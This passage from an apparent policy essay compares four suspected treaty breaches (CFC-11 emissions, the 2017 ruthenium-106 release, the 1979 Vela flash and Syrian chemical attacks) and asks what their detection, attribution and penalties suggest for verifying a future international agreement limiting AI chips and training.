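The treaties governments have signed give better evidence of how they behave. At least four times since 1979, there were signs that someone had broken an international agreement before anyone could show who. The agreements covered ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear accidents, nuclear tests and chemical weapons.

### CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol

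The Montreal Protocol, which every state has ratified, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One is CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Production for such uses had to end by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall gradually.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an average of 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012.

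They then had to rule out innocent explanations, as inspectors would for missing chips. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but that should add only small amounts, mostly in rich countries at first. To explain the rise, old foam and equipment would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half the apparent increase, but not all of it, because the gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which did not happen in simulations with constant emissions. The most likely cause was unreported new production.

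Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave a first clue to the source. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also had more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, and wind calculations traced the air back there. The findings, published online on 16 May 2018, pointed to a region but not to a particular country.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-governmental organisation, looked for the source by buying chemical samples online from Chinese suppliers and testing them. According to Yang (2024), in *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*, it found CFC-11 in the ready-made mixtures that firms use to make foam. The EIA suspected that manufacturers had secretly gone back to the banned gas because its legal substitute had become expensive. It distributed its report at a meeting of the parties in July 2018, less than two months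 after the scientific findings appeared.

### How the parties responded before the source was traced

IISD (2018), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, says delegates at the July meeting agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions". Saudi Arabia denied that the Middle East was producing or using CFC-11. China condemned the EIA's report, which accused 18 Chinese companies, as baseless and said its own investigation had so far not confirmed the findings.

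Japan came closest to proposing a collective penalty. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries replace banned chemicals. Yang, who attended the meeting, quotes a conference summary in which Japan observed that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at its current level if production was continuing in developing countries. A cut would have hurt every country the fund supports, including China, the largest recipient, no matter which country was to blame. Nearly all of these countries had presumably complied.

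In November 2018, 144 parties met in Quito. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, they asked their scientific panels to investigate and asked every party to enforce the ban and report any deviations. They imposed no penalty and went ahead with other business. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) lists 21 decisions, some of which prepared for an amendment on another group of gases that was due to enter into force two months later.

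China had already started its own search, which its government describes in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). In July 2018, officials demolished two illegal plants, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and one in an idle factory in Henan. Between August and October they inspected 1,172 companies, and later fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. They destroyed a third plant in May 2019. China also posted supervisors at all 16 companies that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, as a by-product.

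Officials found only about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 when they raided the three sites, roughly two days' worth of the extra emissions from eastern China. A site's stock on the day of a raid is weak evidence of its past output, and the Liaoning plant had no production records. Even so, China's inspections alone could not have explained the thousands of tonnes unaccounted for.

### The tracing to eastern China

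In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (23 May 2019), published a year after the first paper, Rigby, Park and colleagues traced the increase mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China. When a plume of polluted air arrived, they used wind data to work out where it had come from and how much gas its source had emitted.

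That same day, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quoted a Chinese association that disputed the finding. The association had calculated that the legal chemicals used in China between 2011 and 2017 matched the country's foam output, which left little room for CFC-11. Monitors would use the same kind of accounting for AI chips, and in this case the accounts appeared consistent even though atmospheric measurements showed a breach.

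The parties met again in November 2019. In UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any party that learns it has exceeded its permitted production to explain the circumstances, but they did not identify China as the violator. They also asked their scientists to find the gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

By then emissions were already falling. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measurement networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

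| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (eastern China) or 2014–2018 (world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The uncertainty in total global CFC-11 emissions comes largely from doubt about how long the gas survives in the air. That doubt affects every year alike, so the change from one year to the next is clearer than the uncertainty in the totals suggests. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019.

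### Did naming China stop the emissions?

The dates suggest that scientific attribution did not stop the emissions. According to NOAA, emissions from eastern China had already fallen partway from their earlier peak to their 2019 level by 2018, but Rigby and colleagues did not publish their attribution until May 2019. Montzka and colleagues note that China's inspections also began before then, and they attribute the fall to stricter enforcement after 2017 in China and elsewhere.

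The first paper and the EIA's accusations may have been enough to make China act. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to them, because emissions of related chemicals suggest that illegal production was already declining during 2017–2018. Annual figures cannot show whether the decline began before or after May 2018.

Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global decline in CFC-11 emissions, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points either way. The rest came from unidentified places, because monitoring stations do not cover the whole world. If there were violators in other countries, they seem to have stopped without being named. The publicity may have frightened them, or they may have been buying their CFC-11 from China and lost their supplier.

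Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production also added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam worldwide. That gas will leak for years after the breach, much as models trained during a breach of an AI limit would still exist after it ended.

Yang argues that China avoided formal attribution and a penalty by acting quickly, reporting in detail and inviting in outsiders, including the EIA. The Chinese government also admitted that its monitoring had been extremely weak. But its reputation suffered, and Yang notes that China is now a primary suspect whenever irregular emissions appear. China came under suspicion again over HFC-23, another industrial gas. The United States and China submitted rival draft decisions on it, and the text the parties adopted in 2024, published by UNEP, invites "relevant parties" to act but does not name them.

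Baliga and colleagues argue that such a reputation also makes a state attractive to impersonate. Better monitoring would therefore protect China as well as expose it. In 2024, after discussing the treaty's monitoring gaps for five years, the parties approved a modest 400,000 dollars to assess possible sites for new stations.

### Ruthenium-106 over Europe

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. The levels were too low to harm anyone there. A reactor accident would have released many other radioactive substances, so experts suspected a plant that processes spent nuclear fuel.

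The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radioactivity could cross a border and matter for safety abroad. No government reported one in this case. It was unclear whether this was a breach, because the duty depends on how serious the release could have been for other countries.

The search for the source was much quicker than in the CFC-11 case. Within about a week, Germany's radiation protection office named the southern Urals in Russia as the probable origin. In November the French nuclear safety institute, IRSN, pointed to the area between the Volga and the Urals. Both worked backwards from the measurements using weather data.

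In 2019 a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson of IRSN published a fuller analysis, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*. Using more than 1,300 measurements, they dated the release to 26 or 27 September and considered the Mayak reprocessing complex in the southern Urals a likely source.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied any accident at its plants, and it still denied responsibility after the Russian weather service reported very high ruthenium readings at stations near Mayak in November 2017. Russian officials suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, but IRSN noted that no satellite carrying ruthenium was known to have fallen at the time. A Russian research institute set up an international commission, which met in 2018 and could not agree on the source.

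No government proposed a general penalty or penalized Russia for the release. The convention stayed in force. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mayak changed its practices, because Russia has never accepted that anything happened there. Scientists had located the source with considerable confidence, but they could not make Russia open the facility, and other states had little reason to press it over a cloud that had harmed none of their citizens.

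### The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off two flashes in quick succession. A nuclear test there would have violated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty if one of its parties had carried it out. American officials suspected South Africa and Israel, which had both joined the treaty.

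American aircraft sampled the air in the region and found no fallout. In 1980 a White House panel led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. Two light sensors on the satellite had recorded the flash differently, which suggested a source close to the satellite, perhaps sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid. Scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory and analysts in several intelligence agencies disagreed, citing underwater sound recordings that they thought were evidence of an explosion.

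In February 1980, President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a nuclear test. He did not accuse Israel publicly. Independent researchers have since argued that the flash was a nuclear test. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), by Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright, cites radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep as evidence. As of 2026, no government has officially attributed the flash to any state.

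An official finding that Israel had set off a nuclear device would have put Washington in a difficult position. A 1977 law, the Glenn amendment, required the United States to cut off most aid to any state without recognised nuclear weapons that set off such a device. Israel was one of the largest recipients of American aid, and Carter had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt only six months earlier. These considerations gave the administration a reason to welcome an ambiguous result, but there is no proof that they influenced the panel, whose technical doubts were real.

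This complicates the case for fixing penalties in advance. Baliga and colleagues' model, in which commitment strengthens deterrence, assumes that the government reads the signal honestly. If a finding of guilt automatically triggers a penalty, a government that dislikes the penalty can avoid imposing it by doubting the finding. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting a body that the penalty would not harm interpret the signal.

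The test ban survived. Its other parties did not respond by returning to atmospheric tests, and no government is known to have proposed it.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate covered only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later, under pressure from the United States and Russia, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

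When reports of chlorine attacks began to arrive in 2014, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, created a fact-finding mission with the same restriction. The mission could confirm an attack and describe the weapon but could not name the attacker, even when witnesses reported bombs falling from helicopters and only the government had helicopters.

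In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators used witness accounts, bomb fragments, flight records and chemical analysis. They blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas, and the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Impurities in that sarin matched those in chemicals from Syria's former stockpile.

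Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the findings about the Syrian government and vetoed the renewal of the investigation, which ended in November 2017. Inspectors could again confirm attacks but not identify who was responsible. In June 2018 the parties to the convention voted 82 to 24 in a special session to have the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators. The convention requires only a two-thirds majority for such decisions, so no single state could veto the change.

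The new investigators published their first report in April 2020. They found that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. The investigators did not identify who carried out the April 2018 chlorine attack on Douma until January 2023.

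Some governments have punished a suspected state before investigators assigned blame. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the joint investigators reported. With Britain and France, it struck Syrian sites a week after the attack on Douma. The three governments based these targeted penalties on their own intelligence, and most international lawyers doubted that the strikes were lawful.

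Formal attribution seems to have had little effect. The joint investigators first blamed the Syrian government in 2016, and the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma followed. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the strikes of April 2018, but by then the government had retaken most of the areas it had been attacking, so the decline cannot be clearly credited to the strikes or the investigators. The government lost its voting rights in 2021 and still did not meet the Council's demands. It fell to rebels in December 2024, and the new authorities then invited inspectors back.

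### How the cases compare

The table measures time from when scientists or governments learned of each signal, except for CFC-11, where it measures from when the first paper appeared.

| Case | Time until a public finding pointed to one state | Formal finding by a treaty body | Penalty for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 12 months | None | None |
| Ruthenium-106 | About a week | None | None |
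| Vela flash | No official finding after 47 years | None | None |
| Syria, Khan Shaykhun | Under 7 months | Yes | Missile strike before the finding |
| Syria, Ltamenah | 3 years | Yes | Loss of voting rights a year later |

None of the four agreements lapsed, and apart from Japan's remark about the ozone fund, no prominent proposal would have punished all the parties. After an alarm, the parties usually punished nobody and asked for more information, rather than choosing between collective and targeted punishment.

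States waited for attribution before imposing formal penalties, as the law on countermeasures would have required for any otherwise unlawful response. They still tried to end breaches before they knew who was responsible. In the CFC-11 case, the parties asked all governments to enforce the ban before they knew which one had failed to do so. The request placed little burden on compliant governments, and it resembles the reporting duties and focused investigations that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI agreements.

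The cases differ most in who committed the breach. Small private firms in China made the CFC-11 illegally, so the government could close them without admitting that it had cheated. It also risked its reputation and its support from the fund if it did not act. In Syria, the government that would have had to stop the attacks had ordered them. Russia probably falls in between, because a state company owns Mayak but the release may have been an accident that officials then concealed.

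Naming a state may therefore matter most when its government did not order the breach. Two of the cases fit this idea, but four are too few to establish it. China was also more exposed to outside pressure than Syria's government, which was fighting for survival and had a powerful ally.

Attribution also depended on who controlled the search. Scientists could study the air over Korea, Japan and Europe without asking the suspected states. In Syria the Security Council controlled the investigation, and Russia ended it with a veto. The parties to the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, could outvote Russia. The 2025 draft AI agreement described earlier would, like the Security Council's rules, let the United States and China block findings against themselves.

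### Why the comparison with AI is limited

A gas released into the air drifts across borders, and investigators can use weather records to work out roughly where it came from. A training run leaves no similar trail, because its heat and power use stay close to the building and the finished model does not show where it was trained. The cases that scientists traced within days or months are therefore poor guides to how long investigators would need after a count found chips missing. The Vela flash may be a closer match, because a single satellite detected it and no other evidence settled what caused it.

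Restraint was also easier in these cases. Substitutes for CFC-11 existed, and few governments wanted chemical weapons or saw much use for them. No state could have gained a lasting lead over its rivals by using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. When a party cheated, the others had no reason to fear falling behind and no urge to copy it, but under an AI limit they might have both the reason and the urge.

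For the same reason, the absence of collective punishment in these cases is weak evidence against using it. Threatening to make more CFC-11 would not have deterred a foam manufacturer. The two largest treaties each have more than 190 parties, far too many for such a threat to work in theory. An AI limit might bind only two or three states able to commit a large breach, and each of them would lose a great deal if the others resumed racing.

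The choice of cases also creates a bias. All four became famous because someone detected a possible breach and the treaty survived. The sample leaves out breaches that nobody noticed and agreements that governments quietly abandoned because they suspected cheating they could not prove.
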